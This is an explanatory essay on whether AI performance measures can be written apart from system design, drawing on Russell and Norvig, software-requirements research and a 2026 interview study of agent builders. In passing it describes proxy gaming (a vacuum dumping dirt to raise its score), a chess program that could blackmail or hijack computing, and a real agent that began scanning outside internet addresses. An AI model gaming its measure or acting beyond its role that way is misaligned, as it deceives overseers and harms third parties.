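# Whether performance measures for AI can be specified independently of its design, and who should supply them

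## What is an objective performance measure for an AI system?

A performance measure is a rule for scoring how successfully an AI system behaves. A chess program can be scored by its wins, a medical system by its patients' health and the cost of treating them, and a robot vacuum cleaner by how clean the floor is. Engineers need a measure to compare designs, and many systems learn or plan by trying to increase a score, so the measure affects what they do. A common view in AI is that someone first decides what counts as success, and engineers then look for a design that achieves it. If that is right, the person who writes the measure need not be an engineer or know how the machine will work.

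The best-known statement of this view comes from the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. In the second chapter of the first edition, "Intelligent Agents", they insist on "an objective performance measure imposed by some authority" (Russell and Norvig, 1995). The book became a standard text, and by the fourth edition they could point to a list of over 1,400 schools that had used it (Russell and Norvig, 2021).

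### Agents and their scores

In the textbook's sense, an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. An automated taxi's sensors include cameras and a speedometer, and its effectors include steering and brakes. A complete description of an agent would list the action it takes after every possible sequence of percepts, the inputs from its sensors. The designer's job is to write a program that produces the right actions. The performance measure is separate from that program and is the standard observers use to judge the agent's behaviour.

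Russell and Norvig reject the alternative of asking the agent how well it did, because some agents could not answer and others would delude themselves, as people do when they fail to get something and decide that they never wanted it. In the third edition's version of *Intelligent Agents*, from 2010, they add that an agent scored on its own opinion could become perfectly rational just by believing that it had done perfectly. "Objective" here means only that someone other than the agent judges its performance, by looking at what happened in the environment. Reasonable observers could still choose different measures, and Russell and Norvig say outright that no single measure suits every agent.

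They also distinguish a good score from a rational choice. Suppose a man crosses an empty street to greet a friend and is crushed by a cargo door that falls off an airliner. The outcome was terrible, but crossing was rational, because a rational agent does what it can *expect* to score best, given its percepts and built-in knowledge. One reason they give for not requiring perfection is that nobody could design an agent to always take the action that turns out best without a better way to predict the future. What engineers can sensibly demand of a machine therefore depends on what they can build, even though the score itself does not.

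### The vacuum cleaner

Russell and Norvig's main example is an agent that vacuums a dirty floor. Their first measure is the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. A more sophisticated measure would also count the electricity it uses and the noise it makes. A third gives the highest marks to a machine that also finds time to go windsurfing at the weekend. The measurement period matters too, because a score based only on the first hour would favor a machine that started fast and then idled over one that worked steadily all day.

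The first measure awards points for collected dirt. According to a footnote, a clever agent could score well on it by bringing in a load of dirt each morning and quickly cleaning it up. In the 2010 version, the agent simply dumps the dirt it has collected on the floor and cleans it up again. If a room holds one kilogram of dust, an ordinary cleaner scores one kilogram, but a cleaner that empties itself onto the carpet nine times and picks up the dust each time scores ten.

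The weight of dirt a cleaning machine collects is only a proxy for what its owner wants, a clean floor. Russell and Norvig acknowledge that weighing dirt is easier than finding out how clean a floor is. Their revised measure awards one point for each clean square at each time step. With two squares and 1,000 steps, the maximum score is 2,000, and dumping dirt now loses points. Their general rule is to base the measure on what one wants in the environment, not on how one thinks the agent should behave. Even the revised measure does not determine whether a machine that does a mediocre job all the time is better than one that cleans energetically but takes long breaks, since both can reach the same average cleanliness.

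An exercise at the end of the 1995 chapter challenges the general rule more than the footnote does. Students build a simulated cleaner that earns 100 points for each piece of dirt it vacuums up, loses 1 point for each action, and loses 1,000 points if it switches itself off away from its home square. This is largely the dirt-collected measure that the footnote warned against, but this cleaner can't exploit it by putting dirt on the floor, because it can only go forward, turn right or left, suck up dirt and switch off. Whether the measure is sound therefore depends on what the machine can do, and the people who write the measure have to know that.

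The 2021 edition gives another example of the same dependence. Winning is a good objective for a chess program that can only move pieces. Russell and Norvig point out that if the program could act beyond the board, it could also serve that objective by blackmailing its opponent or hijacking extra computing power.

### Square roots

Some performance measures can be specified without reference to the machine's design. Russell and Norvig's example is the square-root function on a calculator. The percept is a number *x*, entered as keystrokes, and the right action is to display a positive number *z* such that *z*² ≈ *x*, to about 15 decimal places. Anyone can check the answer by multiplying *z* by itself, without knowing how the calculator found it.

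Beside a table of right answers, Russell and Norvig print a short program that produces them by Newton's method. The program starts from the guess *z* = 1 and repeatedly replaces *z* with

*z* − (*z*² − *x*) / (2*z*)

until *z*² is within 10⁻¹⁵ of *x*. For *x* = 1.9 the guesses run 1.45, 1.3802, 1.378406, and the fourth lies within a trillionth of the table's entry, 1.378404875209022. A calculator that stored the whole table and looked up each answer would get the same marks. Russell and Norvig cite this agent as proof that a program can perform well without containing its own performance measure, which is true of the stored table, though an odd thing to say of the Newton program, whose stopping test is very nearly the measure itself.

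The square root case is so clear because arithmetic determines what a square root is, regardless of anyone's preferences, and because checking an answer takes one multiplication. What counts as a clean floor depends partly on preference and is harder to check. Even for square roots, it is hard to choose the tolerance without considering the hardware. Fifteen decimal places suits ordinary computer arithmetic for numbers near 1, but on *x* = 10 the program would never stop on a standard machine, because the nearest numbers the machine can store have squares that differ from 10 by more than 10⁻¹⁵.

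### Who is the authority?

Russell and Norvig don't say who the authority is, except to describe it as "we as outside observers", who set the standard and then apply it. But "we" also design the agents, which is the stated aim of the book, so these observers are outside the agent but still part of the engineering team.

In the chapter's own software, one programmer may well write both the vacuum-cleaner agent and the simulator that runs and scores it. Russell and Norvig warn anyone who writes both not to let the agent read the simulator's variables, which protects the test from the agent. They don't warn programmers against letting their plans for the agent influence how they score it.

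The choice of authority matters because most measures involve trade-offs. Russell and Norvig's measure for an automated taxi includes reaching the right destination, low fuel use, a short trip, few traffic violations, little disturbance to other drivers, safety, comfort and profit, and they note that some of these goals conflict. A passenger, a fleet owner and a cyclist would weigh them differently, and Russell and Norvig give no way to choose among the three.

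Later editions drop the authority. In 2010 the wording becomes "typically, a designer will devise one". In 2021 Russell and Norvig place the measure, at least initially, in the mind of the designer or in the minds of the users, who can be very different people. They also stop assuming that the machine has a fixed and fully known objective. Because people can seldom state everything they want, some machines may have to stay uncertain about the measure and learn more about it over time. For most of the book, though, they still assume that someone can specify it correctly.

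Programmers are still taught the working advice, although the word "authority" is no longer used. In *PEAS for Agent AI*, Liberty (2026) teaches the later editions' checklist of performance, environment, actuators and sensors. Liberty advises programmers to judge the state of the environment, not the agent's internal state, and to think hard about the goal before writing any code.

### Three senses of independence

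"Imposed by some authority" combines three claims, and a measure can satisfy some without the others. A measure has *independence in time* if it is complete before design begins. Russell and Norvig ask for this only loosely, saying that one should have "a pretty good idea" of the goals or performance measure before designing. A measure has *independence in content* if it refers only to results in the world and never to how the system works. The square-root rule meets this condition, but the student exercise does not, because it deducts a point per action and what counts as one action depends on the machine. A cleaner that could turn right round in one move would lose fewer points than one that needs two quarter turns. A measure has *independence in authorship* if someone other than the designer writes it. For a student who does the exercise, the measure is independent in time and authorship,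 since somebody else finished it in advance, but not in content.

From September 2014, every vacuum cleaner sold in the European Union needed an energy label under detailed rules set by the European Commission. For any model that a manufacturer began to design after that date, an outside body had therefore already fixed the performance measure. But the rules required laboratories to test each cleaner with an empty receptacle. According to Courthouse News, Dyson, a British company that makes bagless machines, objected that dust clogs a bag in real use and reduces suction and energy efficiency, a loss that a test with an empty receptacle does not measure.

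The General Court of the European Union at first upheld energy labelling rules under which vacuum cleaners were tested with an empty receptacle, because Dyson had not shown that any other test was more reliable, accurate and reproducible (*Dyson's action for annulment of the regulation on energy labelling of vacuum cleaners*, 2015). Dyson appealed, and the higher court ordered the General Court to reconsider (Euronews, 2018). The General Court then annulled the rules because testing with an empty receptacle did not come as close as possible to actual conditions of use (*The General Court annuls the regulation on the energy labelling of vacuum cleaners*, 2018).

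The Commission's measure was therefore independent of the machines' design in when it was written and who wrote it, but not in its content. It specified the condition of the receptacle, a part inside the machine, and according to Dyson that clause favoured one mechanism over another. A test with a half-full receptacle would still refer to that part. A measure that left the receptacle out would have to record the energy households use to get their floors clean, which would be slower and much harder to repeat. Russell and Norvig had noted the same difficulty in a footnote on the choice between weighing dirt and inspecting the floor.

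### Requirements, specifications, rewards and benchmarks

A performance measure is easy to confuse with related terms such as *requirement*. A requirement is something that the people who want the system need it to do, stated in their own terms, such as that the hall should look clean when visitors arrive. A measure can exist without a requirement. IEC (2020), an international standard for testing household cleaning robots, describes how to measure the characteristics that interest users but expressly sets no performance requirements. One of its measures is the weight of collected dust, which is safe enough to use where the testers control how much dust there is. The measures are also specific to robots, which, according to the summary from the standards publisher DIN Media, should not generally be compared with other types of cleaner because of the way they operate in the home.

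A *specification* is a statement of what a system must do, precise enough to build from and check against. The square-root rule meets this standard, but "Keep the hall clean" doesn't until somebody decides how clean the hall must be, by when, and what the system should do if visitors bring a dog.

A *reward function* is the numerical signal that engineers train a learning system to maximise. It may differ from the *task metric*, the score that the designer ultimately cares about. *Designing embedded agents to optimize end-user objectives*, a 1997 conference paper, starts from one reason for this difference, which is that a control program can use only the distinctions its sensors support, while users want to judge the result in terms the machine may be unable to perceive. For example, the cleaner in the student exercise has a light sensor underneath that detects dirt, but it cannot register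 that the room looks tidy. It is also hard to say how far engineers can write a reward without knowing what kind of learner will receive it.

Researchers compare systems using a *benchmark*, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Russell and Norvig explain that one task is not enough, because a chess program tuned to a single opponent might exploit that opponent's weaknesses and play badly against everyone else. Strictly, they write, the measure should be the agent's average score over environments that a generator selects "with certain likelihoods". Whoever sets the likelihoods therefore determines part of the measure. For example, if most of the test rooms are bare and square, a robot cleaner that gets stuck under sofas will still score well. Mathematical definitions of intelligence average over far larger sets of environments, but someone must still choose the likelihoods.

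It is still unclear whether anyone can write a performance measure for a practical task, as opposed to computing a square root, without referring to the machine's design, or who should supply the measure. Engineers might leave the writing to *domain experts*, people skilled in the field where the system will work, such as physicians or mathematicians, or to an outside body like the Commission. But the engineers would still have to turn the measure into something a machine can run and a test can score, and their own ideas about intelligence could influence it at that step.

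## Can the requirements be completed before the system is built?

Someone who orders a new kind of AI system may find out what they want from it only by watching it work, so a measure written in advance could reward the wrong things. The European Commission didn't have this problem when it set its test for vacuum cleaners, because people had been using them for about a century and knew what they were for. Software engineers have argued since the 1970s about whether anyone can finish the requirements before building starts, and most of the evidence on independence in time comes from that argument.

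### The case for specifying first

In 1972 the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra predicted that programmers would be able to build systems virtually free of bugs before the end of the decade. He thought the only effective way to raise confidence in a program significantly was to prove it correct, and that programmers should develop the proof and the program together. Such a proof shows that the program does what its specification states, so it requires an exact specification. In his 1981 Turing Award lecture, the British computer scientist Tony Hoare said that an unclear specification is one of the surest signs of a deficient program, and that engineers must remove both faults before the project begins. Partridge and Wilks, in *Does AI have a methodology different from Software Engineering?*, a 1986 report from New Mexico State University, quote both men as advocates of a method that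 they then reject for AI.

Russell and Norvig's square-root program is a small example of what a proof can add. Its stopping test guarantees that any number it displays satisfies the rule, but a programmer who tried to prove that the program always stops would discover the problem with *x* = 10 without running it.

A specification written first also lets users and implementors work separately. *Specifying and Prototyping* (Berry and Wing, 1984) sets out the traditional argument that a specification serves as a contract between them. The user can learn what the system will do without reading or running the program, and the implementor can satisfy the contract without knowing anything about the users. People can also look for dangerous behaviour before the system is built. If such contracts are possible for AI, an authority could write the performance measure and take no further part. However,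 Berry and Wing don't think specifications are always independent of design, since an unskilled author may include premature design decisions.

Börger, in *Why Programming Must Be Supported by Modeling and How?*, gives a detailed version of this division of labour. Domain experts are responsible for the requirements. They also write down the domain assumptions, which are the facts about the surroundings that the engineers may rely on. The engineers distil from the requirements a specification of how the software should behave, and both parties check it. If *R* stands for the requirements, *A* for the assumptions and *S* for the specification, the engineers have to find an *S* such that

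*S* and *A* together imply *R*.

Suppose the owner of a robot cleaner requires the hall to look clean when visitors arrive at six. The engineers might specify that the robot cross every square once an hour and keep vacuuming wherever its sensor detects dirt. This is enough only if the sensor detects whatever a visitor would notice. If it misses white dog hair, which the dog's owner could have warned the engineers about, the robot meets its specification but the hall still looks dirty.

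We can prove mathematically that *S* and *A* imply *R*, but not that *A* is true of the hall or that *R* is what the owner wants. Börger therefore has experts and engineers inspect the documents together, and run them as a model where they can, before anyone writes the program. He and his colleagues did this for part of FALKO, a system for constructing and checking railway timetables. The requirements came as a set of scenarios, and the team started to produce the final code only after the model behaved as expected on them. Börger says the code worked for years in Vienna's transport system without failing.

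Börger also quotes the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who traced nearly all the serious accidents involving software over twenty years to flawed requirements rather than coding errors. Her finding is a good reason to take more care over requirements at the start, and it also suggests that engineers often build from flawed ones.

Even Börger concludes that nobody can guarantee that the original requirements documents are complete and correct until the final code is ready. Conflicts often come to light only when engineers work out the fine detail, and the engineers may have to return to those documents to resolve them. His method keeps much of the independence in authorship, because the experts are still responsible for defining the system's purpose, but they can't be sure of finishing before the engineers do.

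### How building changes the specification

Swartout and Balzer (1982), in *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation*, gave two reasons why engineers cannot separate the two activities. One is that the available technology may force a change to the specification. Their example is a stack, a store in which the last item added is the first removed. As specified, it can grow without limit. If the programmer implements it as an array, a block of memory of fixed size, it may have a maximum depth, and somebody has to add that limit to the specification and decide what happens when a user exceeds it. A linked list, in which each item records where to find the next, is limited only by the available memory. The calculator that never finishes on *x* = 10 has the same kind of problem, and its owner would have to accept fewer decimal places.

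Building a system can also suggest features that nobody asked for. Swartout and Balzer describe a programmer who needs a search command for a text editor and reuses an existing pattern-matching routine. The routine accepts wild cards, symbols that stand for any character, so a search for "c?t" might find both "cat" and "cut". The feature is useful and already there, so the programmer adds it to the specification. It may also interfere slightly with the original requirement, because a user who wants to find an actual question mark now needs a special way to search for one.

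An early specification was still possible in both examples. A careful author could have asked for a stack of at least 1,000 items and let the programmer choose how to build it, and an editor without wild cards would still have met the customer's order. But a specification that nobody may revise leaves out whatever people learn during development. Someone judging the editor with wild cards by the original document would give it no extra credit, and might mark it down for mishandling question marks.

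Swartout and Balzer illustrate both arguments with the controller for a package router, a sorting machine that several other researchers have used as a test case. Börger and Raschke describe how it works in *Modeling a Package Router*. A package arrives with a destination code and slides down through pipes and two-way switches, which the controller sets to steer it into the right bin. The controller must not flip a switch while a package is inside. Packages slide at different speeds, so one may catch up with another, and if the two need opposite settings, the second goes the wrong way. The written requirements allow this error if the machine reports it.

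Börger and Raschke point out that a router could therefore satisfy the requirements while sending every package to the wrong bin. Presumably the customer took it for granted that most packages should reach the right one. A new rule at the entrance fixes this. When a package has a different destination from the one before, the machine holds it back long enough for the switches to flip. The length of the delay depends on how fast packages slide, which a programmer can't work out from the software alone.

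The repair requires waiting, which slows the sorting. If the owner scored the router only on the share of packages that reach the right bin, it could get a perfect score by admitting one package at a time and waiting for it to land. The score also has to count packages per hour, and someone has to decide how much delay is acceptable to save one package. Börger and Raschke found the gap in a model, without running a machine, which supports the advice to think hard before programming. But they raise it only after setting out a whole controller, so it also fits Swartout and Balzer's account.

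Berry and Wing suggest why both approaches can work. They list successful projects that began with a formal specification, mostly secure systems, and others that began with a prototype, such as the Unix operating system. In both groups, the developers had already worked through the problem once, in a formal language that a computer could check, before they wrote the delivered software. Berry and Wing suspect that this mattered more than whether the first attempt was a specification or a program. This is a conjecture, since they looked at successes and had no controlled experiment. If they are right, the success of a project that began with a specification is no evidence that its first specification was complete.

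### Run, understand, debug, edit

Stacks and package routers involve little intelligence. Partridge and Wilks argue that the problem is worse for parts of AI, because nobody could write the full specification at any stage.

Partridge and Wilks call the strict method SPIV, for Specify-Prove-Implement-Verify. Engineers write a formal specification of the problem, prove that their algorithm meets it, write the program and verify the result. They accept that practical programmers seldom work like this, so they also define a weaker version, SAT, for complete Specification And Testability. SAT requires no proof, but the specification must still be complete, and it must be possible to determine definitely whether the result of every run is correct. The square-root rule meets SAT's requirements because one multiplication is enough to check any result.

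Partridge and Wilks argue that several methods that seem more flexible still rely on SAT. One proposal of the time, by Balzer and others, let engineers revise a formal specification repeatedly and had software turn it more or less automatically into a program. Partridge and Wilks object that this still assumes there is a formal specification to revise. They have similar doubts about rapid prototyping as practised by the builders of expert systems, which are programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists. They think one quick trial version is unlikely to reveal enough to fully specify the real system.

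Partridge and Wilks propose their own method, RUDE (Run-Understand-Debug-Edit). The programmer runs a program that does part of the job, works out why it behaved as it did, corrects it and runs it again. The specification is itself executable and grows with each round. Partridge and Wilks admit that this is a tidier form of the "hacking" that AI researchers already practised. To make it respectable, researchers would need ways to infer from a program's behaviour what to change in its structure, and to stop repeated edits from making the program messier. They concede that a version that yields reliable, maintainable software is "not close at hand".

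Partridge and Wilks's main example is natural language. SPIV and SAT both need what they call a circumscribable problem, one where the correct cases form a decidable set. A set is decidable if some procedure can determine, in finitely many steps, whether any given candidate belongs to it. The even numbers are decidable because the last digit shows whether a number is even. Partridge and Wilks deny that the meaningful sentences of English form a decidable set. However someone describes the set, speakers will produce meaningful utterances outside it in everyday conversation. For instance, a specifier might rule that only living things drink, and then a driver complains that the car drinks petrol. Partridge and Wilks expect a machine to handle such cases by relaxing its rules when there is a reason to. They think that linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky, who wanted grammars that covered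 a decidable set of sentences, were leading AI in the wrong direction.

If no sharp line separates right answers from wrong ones, a correct program is the wrong goal. Partridge and Wilks propose *adequacy* instead, which they suggest might usefully mean a lack of major inadequacies in performance. For example, a sentence may have several more or less adequate meanings in a given context, and it would be misguided to mark one right and the rest wrong. Adequacy is a much looser standard than accuracy to 15 decimal places, and somebody has to look at what the program does and decide which failures are major.

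They also argued that proof was of little use to AI, since nobody could name a useful AI program that people trusted because of a proof. Proof has since been more successful in other software. Börger cites an electronic purse and a file system for flash memory that researchers verified down to the code with KIV, a computer program for checking proofs. In both cases people could say exactly what the system must do. A payment should not create money, and a power cut should not ruin the files. Specification is therefore the harder obstacle for a program that has to understand a complaint about a car.

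### Impossible, or only difficult?

Taken literally, the claim about decidability is too strong for any actual machine. Suppose a system accepts messages of up to 1,000 characters, typed on a keyboard with 100 symbols. There are about 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible messages, which is a finite number. If each message is either meaningful or not, a complete list of the meaningful ones exists mathematically, and a program could decide every case by checking the list. Nobody could write or store the list, but that obstacle is only practical. Dijkstra hoped that people who kept to manageable problems would repeatedly find that a seemingly intractable one could be broken into parts. Partridge and Wilks think this is demonstrably wrong for language, but the failure of past descriptions doesn't prove that every future one must fail.

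The argument that speakers can always use language in ways a description of it doesn't cover is more convincing. If someone uses an old word in a new way, and other people understand it, the set of meaningful sentences has changed. A specification that was complete may then become incomplete, however much work went into it. But this doesn't make every task that involves language open-ended. A machine that sells train tickets, for example, can have passengers choose their stations from a menu.

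Stone (2003), in *Agents in the Real World*, explains that ordinary programmers routinely stipulate what inputs a program will accept and leave it to other people to comply. A compiler, which translates a programming language into machine instructions, works only on text that fits a formal grammar. But the designer of a robot has to accept whatever inputs nature provides. Stone imagines a toy dog that fetches balls, and a slightly malicious child who lures it from a sunny room into a dark closet, where it can see little until its camera's aperture opens. A parent who asked for a dog that fetches balls would probably not have thought of the aperture.

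Engineers can often make an open-ended task specifiable by restricting it, for example to menus or well-lit rooms. The requirements can then be completed before the system is built, but only because the people writing them knew what the machine could handle. Their content therefore still depends partly on the system's design.

The argument also applies more directly to specifications than to performance measures. A specification of the kind Dijkstra wanted must define what counts as correct for every input, while a measure only has to score what happens. Nobody can list the best move for every chess position, yet the rule that a win beats a draw and a draw beats a loss was complete long before anyone wrote a chess program. An authority could similarly decide in advance to score a language system by the share of its replies that fluent speakers find acceptable. This short rule would not need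 revising when new phrases appear. However, the speakers would decide what is acceptable only after seeing the replies, so most of the measure's content would be settled after the machine is built. The rule also relies on them to apply a steady standard, which is doubtful because people's criteria tend to change as they grade, a problem known as criteria drift.

### How teams build AI agents now

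Engineers have since built language models without first specifying the meaningful sentences of English, and people who build products on those models work much as Partridge and Wilks recommended. Cannavale, Della Porta and colleagues interviewed 36 practitioners for *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents* (2026). All of them worked on AI agents, meaning programs in which a large language model reasons and uses software tools to pursue a user's goal. Twenty-two worked in Europe, eight in Canada and six in the United States. Twenty-six were software developers or engineers, and 23 built for outside clients.

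The interviews lasted 60 to 90 minutes. The researchers used a form of grounded theory, a method that derives a theory from the data instead of testing an existing one. They coded the transcripts line by line, looked for gaps in the emerging categories and recruited more people who might fill them. They stopped after 11 interviews in a row had added no new properties or relationships. Six participants then reviewed and confirmed the result.

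Cannavale and colleagues call their theory Behavioral Agent Requirement Discovery, or BARD. It describes a cycle with four phases:

1. **Scope.** The team starts from a vague need and decides which parts call for an agent and which for ordinary software. This phase often ends with a small working version instead of a written specification.
2. **Build.** The team chooses a model and tools and writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives along with each user's request. One developer put 80% of the work at the level of prompting.
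3. **Evaluate.** The team tries the agent on test sets and awkward cases, with repeated runs because the same input can produce different behaviour. A person then decides whether to accept it.
4. **Discover.** Failures reveal requirements that nobody had written down, and the team turns them into criteria for the next round.

In one project, an agent assigned to analyse logs took its "analyst" persona too literally and began writing scripts to scan outside internet addresses. The developer proposed a drastic rewrite of the system prompt. The team would presumably have agreed beforehand that a log analyser shouldn't interfere with other people's computers, but there was no reason to write this down because an ordinary log analyser can't do so. The scoring in Russell and Norvig's student exercise also depended on what the machine could do, since awarding points for collected dirt was safe only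 because the cleaner couldn't put dirt back.

Another team reviewed its agent's failures and added a requirement that the agent avoid ungrounded confidence, and the product manager delayed the release. Twenty-four of the 36 participants contributed to the finding that requirements take shape during the work.

According to Cannavale and colleagues, the cycle blurs distinctions that engineers usually make. Teams describe the behaviour they will accept instead of specifying an exact output, so a requirement becomes an evaluation criterion. The system prompt is even harder to classify, because developers write it like code but it also specifies what the agent must do. One participant called it a requirements decision, while another saw it as a technical tweak. In follow-up comments, participants said that it often replaces a separate specification and becomes the main requirements document. If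 evaluators score the agent on how well it follows its prompt, they are judging it against part of its own design.

The requirements can still come, to some extent, from people other than the builders. Cannavale and colleagues write, without giving a count, that the people who run the cycle are rarely the ones who accept its result. The client or management usually has that authority, and participants added that legal requirements such as the European Union's AI Act can block a design before anyone tests it. But one participant said that the client has the final say after the team has supplied "all the information and stats", so the builders still help decide what the client sees.

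The study is good evidence that teams discover requirements late, but much weaker evidence that they have to. Interviews alone can't establish how much of the late discovery was unavoidable, and the researchers did not compare these teams with others that had tried to write full requirements first. They relied on what people said about their work and did not watch them do it or examine their prompts and test sets. They found participants through their own contacts, referrals and a LinkedIn post, and no outsider audited their coding of the interviews.

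Cannavale and colleagues say that the cycle exists because agents are non-deterministic. That can't be the whole explanation, because randomness alone could be handled with a statistical criterion, such as success in 95 runs out of 100, which a client could set before the system is built. Partridge and Wilks also recommended much the same cycle in 1986 without appealing to randomness. Their explanation, that nobody can list the acceptable behaviour in an open-ended task, fits the log analyser better. It also fits the study's main exception, a small and well-defined project whose first requirements were "pretty spot on", according to the participant who worked on it.

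Cannavale and colleagues expect their theory to hold less well in heavily regulated or safety-critical fields, where people must settle more of the requirements in advance. An early deadline ensures that requirements get written, but they can still be wrong. The European rules on vacuum cleaners were complete before manufacturers designed many of the machines they covered, but the court still annulled them.

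## How do an engineer's ideas about intelligence get into a specification?

An engineer's assumptions are harder to spot in the words that describe a task than in an explicit rule about the machine's design, such as the dust receptacle clause in the European test for vacuum cleaners. Someone who asks for a robot that picks up litter has already divided the world into litter and everything else. That division belongs to an *ontology*, the set of objects, events and relations that a description or program assumes to exist. During the 1980s, AI researchers disagreed about whether designers could specify an intelligent machine without building in their own ontology. If they can't, a measure that refers only to results in the world may still suit one kind of machine better than another.

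### Goals and knowledge without a mechanism

Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, made the classic case for describing an agent without its mechanism. *The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1980) starts from the levels at which engineers already describe computers. An electrical engineer works with voltages, while a programmer works with symbols and can mostly ignore the voltages. Newell added a *knowledge level* above the program, where an agent has only goals, knowledge and a body that can perform certain actions. Its behaviour follows the *principle of rationality*: if the agent knows that an action will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action.

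Suppose a robot cleaner's goal is a clean hall and it knows there is mud by the front door. An observer can predict that it will go to the door without knowing whether it uses a map, a set of rules or something else. Newell defines knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent so that its behaviour follows from the principle of rationality. A goal is a state of affairs in the environment. Designers can therefore describe what a component should do before deciding how it will work inside. Russell and Norvig's advice to base the measure on what one wants in the environment fits this scheme.

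Newell admitted that the knowledge level is radically incomplete. He illustrated this with Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, in which a princess's lover must open one of two doors. Behind one is a tiger, and behind the other is the princess's beautiful rival, whom he would have to marry. The princess knows what is behind each door and signals one to him, but the story ends without revealing what is behind it. Even a full account of what she knows and wants wouldn't predict her choice, because her goals conflict.

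A robot cleaner could have the same trouble if its owner wants both a clean hall and a quiet house, and somebody brings in mud while the baby is asleep. Unless the owner has said how much noise a clean hall is worth, the engineer who writes the program will decide, perhaps without noticing. One could give the agent a complete set of preferences over every combination of circumstances, but Newell thought this abandoned the enterprise, because such preferences dictate each action directly.

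### Designer, machine and observer

William Clancey, a researcher on expert systems, thought that descriptions like Newell's hid the person who made them. *The Frame of Reference Problem in Cognitive Modeling* (Clancey, 1989) separated three things that researchers often confused: the designer's assumptions about the world, the machine's interaction with its surroundings, and an observer's account of the patterns in its behaviour. A visitor might say that a robot cleaner avoids the stairs. Its circuit may simply reverse the wheels when a sensor underneath detects no reflection. The visitor, and probably the designer, would use the word "stairs", but nothing in the circuit need represent stairs. The *frame of reference problem* is that people mistake one of these descriptions for another. For Clancey, a specification is the designer's description, and it depends on what the designer notices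 and wants.

A companion paper, *The Knowledge Level Reinterpreted* (Clancey, 1989), applied this to Newell. Clancey and Newell agreed that an observer ascribes knowledge to an agent, but Clancey concluded that such a description covers the agent and its environment together, over time, from the observer's point of view. He compared it to tennis elbow, which nobody can explain by examining the player alone, because it results from a long pattern of interaction with the surroundings. Different observers may then need different descriptions, and none of these is the one true model. Newell had insisted that computer levels are real, and "not just a point of view".

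Clancey compared four ways of building machines and asked where the knowledge was in each. In *classical planning*, the designer stores descriptions of the world, such as a map and a list of constraints, in the program's memory, and the program uses them as instructions. The designer's ontology is easy to find in these descriptions. If the map contains rooms and doors but no puddles, the robot can plan a route to the kitchen but not one round a puddle.

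Philip Agre, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described objects by their role in what the robot was doing. One of his programs played a video game in which the player kicks ice cubes to destroy bees. It could refer to a cube by a description such as "the-ice-cube-that-the-ice-cube-I-just-kicked-will-collide-with", so it needed no map that gave every cube a name and position. But Agre had still decided that cubes, bees and kicks were what mattered.

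The artist Harold Cohen faced a harder problem with AARON, a program meant to produce new drawings of people in a garden, because any description of the drawings he built into it would limit what it could draw. He gave it only sparse information about objects and no picture of the finished work. AARON generates each line by comparing the drawing so far with a desired end state, under simple two-dimensional constraints such as finding enough space. Viewers describe the figures as standing in depth, but the program's rules don't include depth.

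AARON gives the textbook view some support. Without knowing how the program works, a gallery visitor could score its drawings on whether the people in them appear to stand at different distances. Clancey's separation of observer from mechanism makes such a score possible. That separation is harder to maintain when the designer is also the observer, because the designer can easily judge the machine in the terms that were convenient for building it.

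### What a formal specification leaves in place

The remaining case is the most important for anyone who hopes that mathematics will remove the designer's point of view. Stanley Rosenschein specified robots in logic. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, rejected the usual idea that a machine knows a fact only if it stores the fact as a sentence or can derive it from other stored sentences. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The synthesis of digital machines with provable epistemic properties*, instead defined knowledge as a correlation between the state of the machine and the state of its environment. Roughly,

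a machine in state *s* knows *p* if *p* is true in every possible situation in which the machine is in state *s*.

The designer specifies which correlations the machine should maintain and compiles this specification into a circuit. The circuit need not contain any sentences about the world.

Suppose a robot cleaner has one sensor, which switches on when the floor beneath it is dark. If dirt is the only dark thing on any floor the robot could visit, the robot knows there is dirt below whenever its sensor is on. Now suppose some houses have black rugs. The sensor could be on over a clean rug, so the same robot in the same state no longer knows there is dirt. The designer has added a situation to the list of possible ones without changing the circuit.

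Clancey grants that Rosenschein's method makes the designer's assumptions explicit and consistent. But he objects that the formulas still express the designer's view of the world, which may change, and that turning them into a circuit affects only how efficiently the machine runs. He adds that nobody can objectively specify what the notation means.

This conflates two problems, one more serious than the other. Whether a house contains black rugs is a fact anyone can check, and it is the kind of domain assumption that Börger asks experts to write down. But inspecting the house won't show whether confetti on the morning after a party counts as dirt, or whether soil spilled from a plant pot onto a balcony does. Somebody has to decide, and the proof that the circuit meets its specification is equally valid whatever they decide, so it can't show whether they chose well.

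A designer also doesn't avoid the problem by leaving symbols out of the program. In *Anti-Boxology*, a doctoral thesis on AI and culture, Sengers (1998) imagines a robot that processes a camera image into one of two signals. One triggers a walking style for carpets and the other a style for everywhere else. The code may contain no variable named "on-carpet", but the designer must have had that category in mind to build the robot. Sengers argues that cultural assumptions engineers believe they have excluded tend to come back in ways that are harder to see.

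Ordinary words make it easier for an engineer's ideas about intelligence to get into a specification. In *Toward a Critical Technical Practice*, Agre (1997) drew on his own training in AI to describe how a term such as "planning" has both an everyday meaning and a formal one. A programmer can define a plan as a particular data structure and then describe almost any orderly human behaviour as the execution of plans. The work seems precise because the term is formally defined, and it seems to apply everywhere because the term keeps its everyday meaning. Agre thought that designers who carried a technique from one field to another in this way often made very unreasonable assumptions without knowing it. His account is one person's recollection, and the ethnographers who watched engineers turn experts' knowledge into programs are better placed to judge how common the habit was.

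### Two ways to keep a house clean

Suppose a family asks for a robot to keep the house clean, and two engineers each write a performance measure for it. Both follow Russell and Norvig's advice and score only the state of the house.

One engineer thinks of a house as a floor divided into squares, each of which is clean or dirty at any moment. If there are *N* squares and *T* time steps, the floor score is

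*F* = (1 / *NT*) × the sum of *c*(*i*, *t*) over all squares and times,

where *c*(*i*, *t*) is 1 if square *i* is clean at time *t* and 0 otherwise. This is Russell and Norvig's revised vacuum-cleaner measure, divided by the maximum score.

The other engineer thinks of a house as a place where people do things, such as eat breakfast, play and receive visitors. A room is ready for an occasion if people can begin without having to clean it or clear anything away. With *E* occasions in a day, the readiness score is

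*P* = (1 / *E*) × the sum of *r*(*e*) over all occasions,

where *r*(*e*) is 1 if the room is ready for occasion *e* and 0 otherwise.

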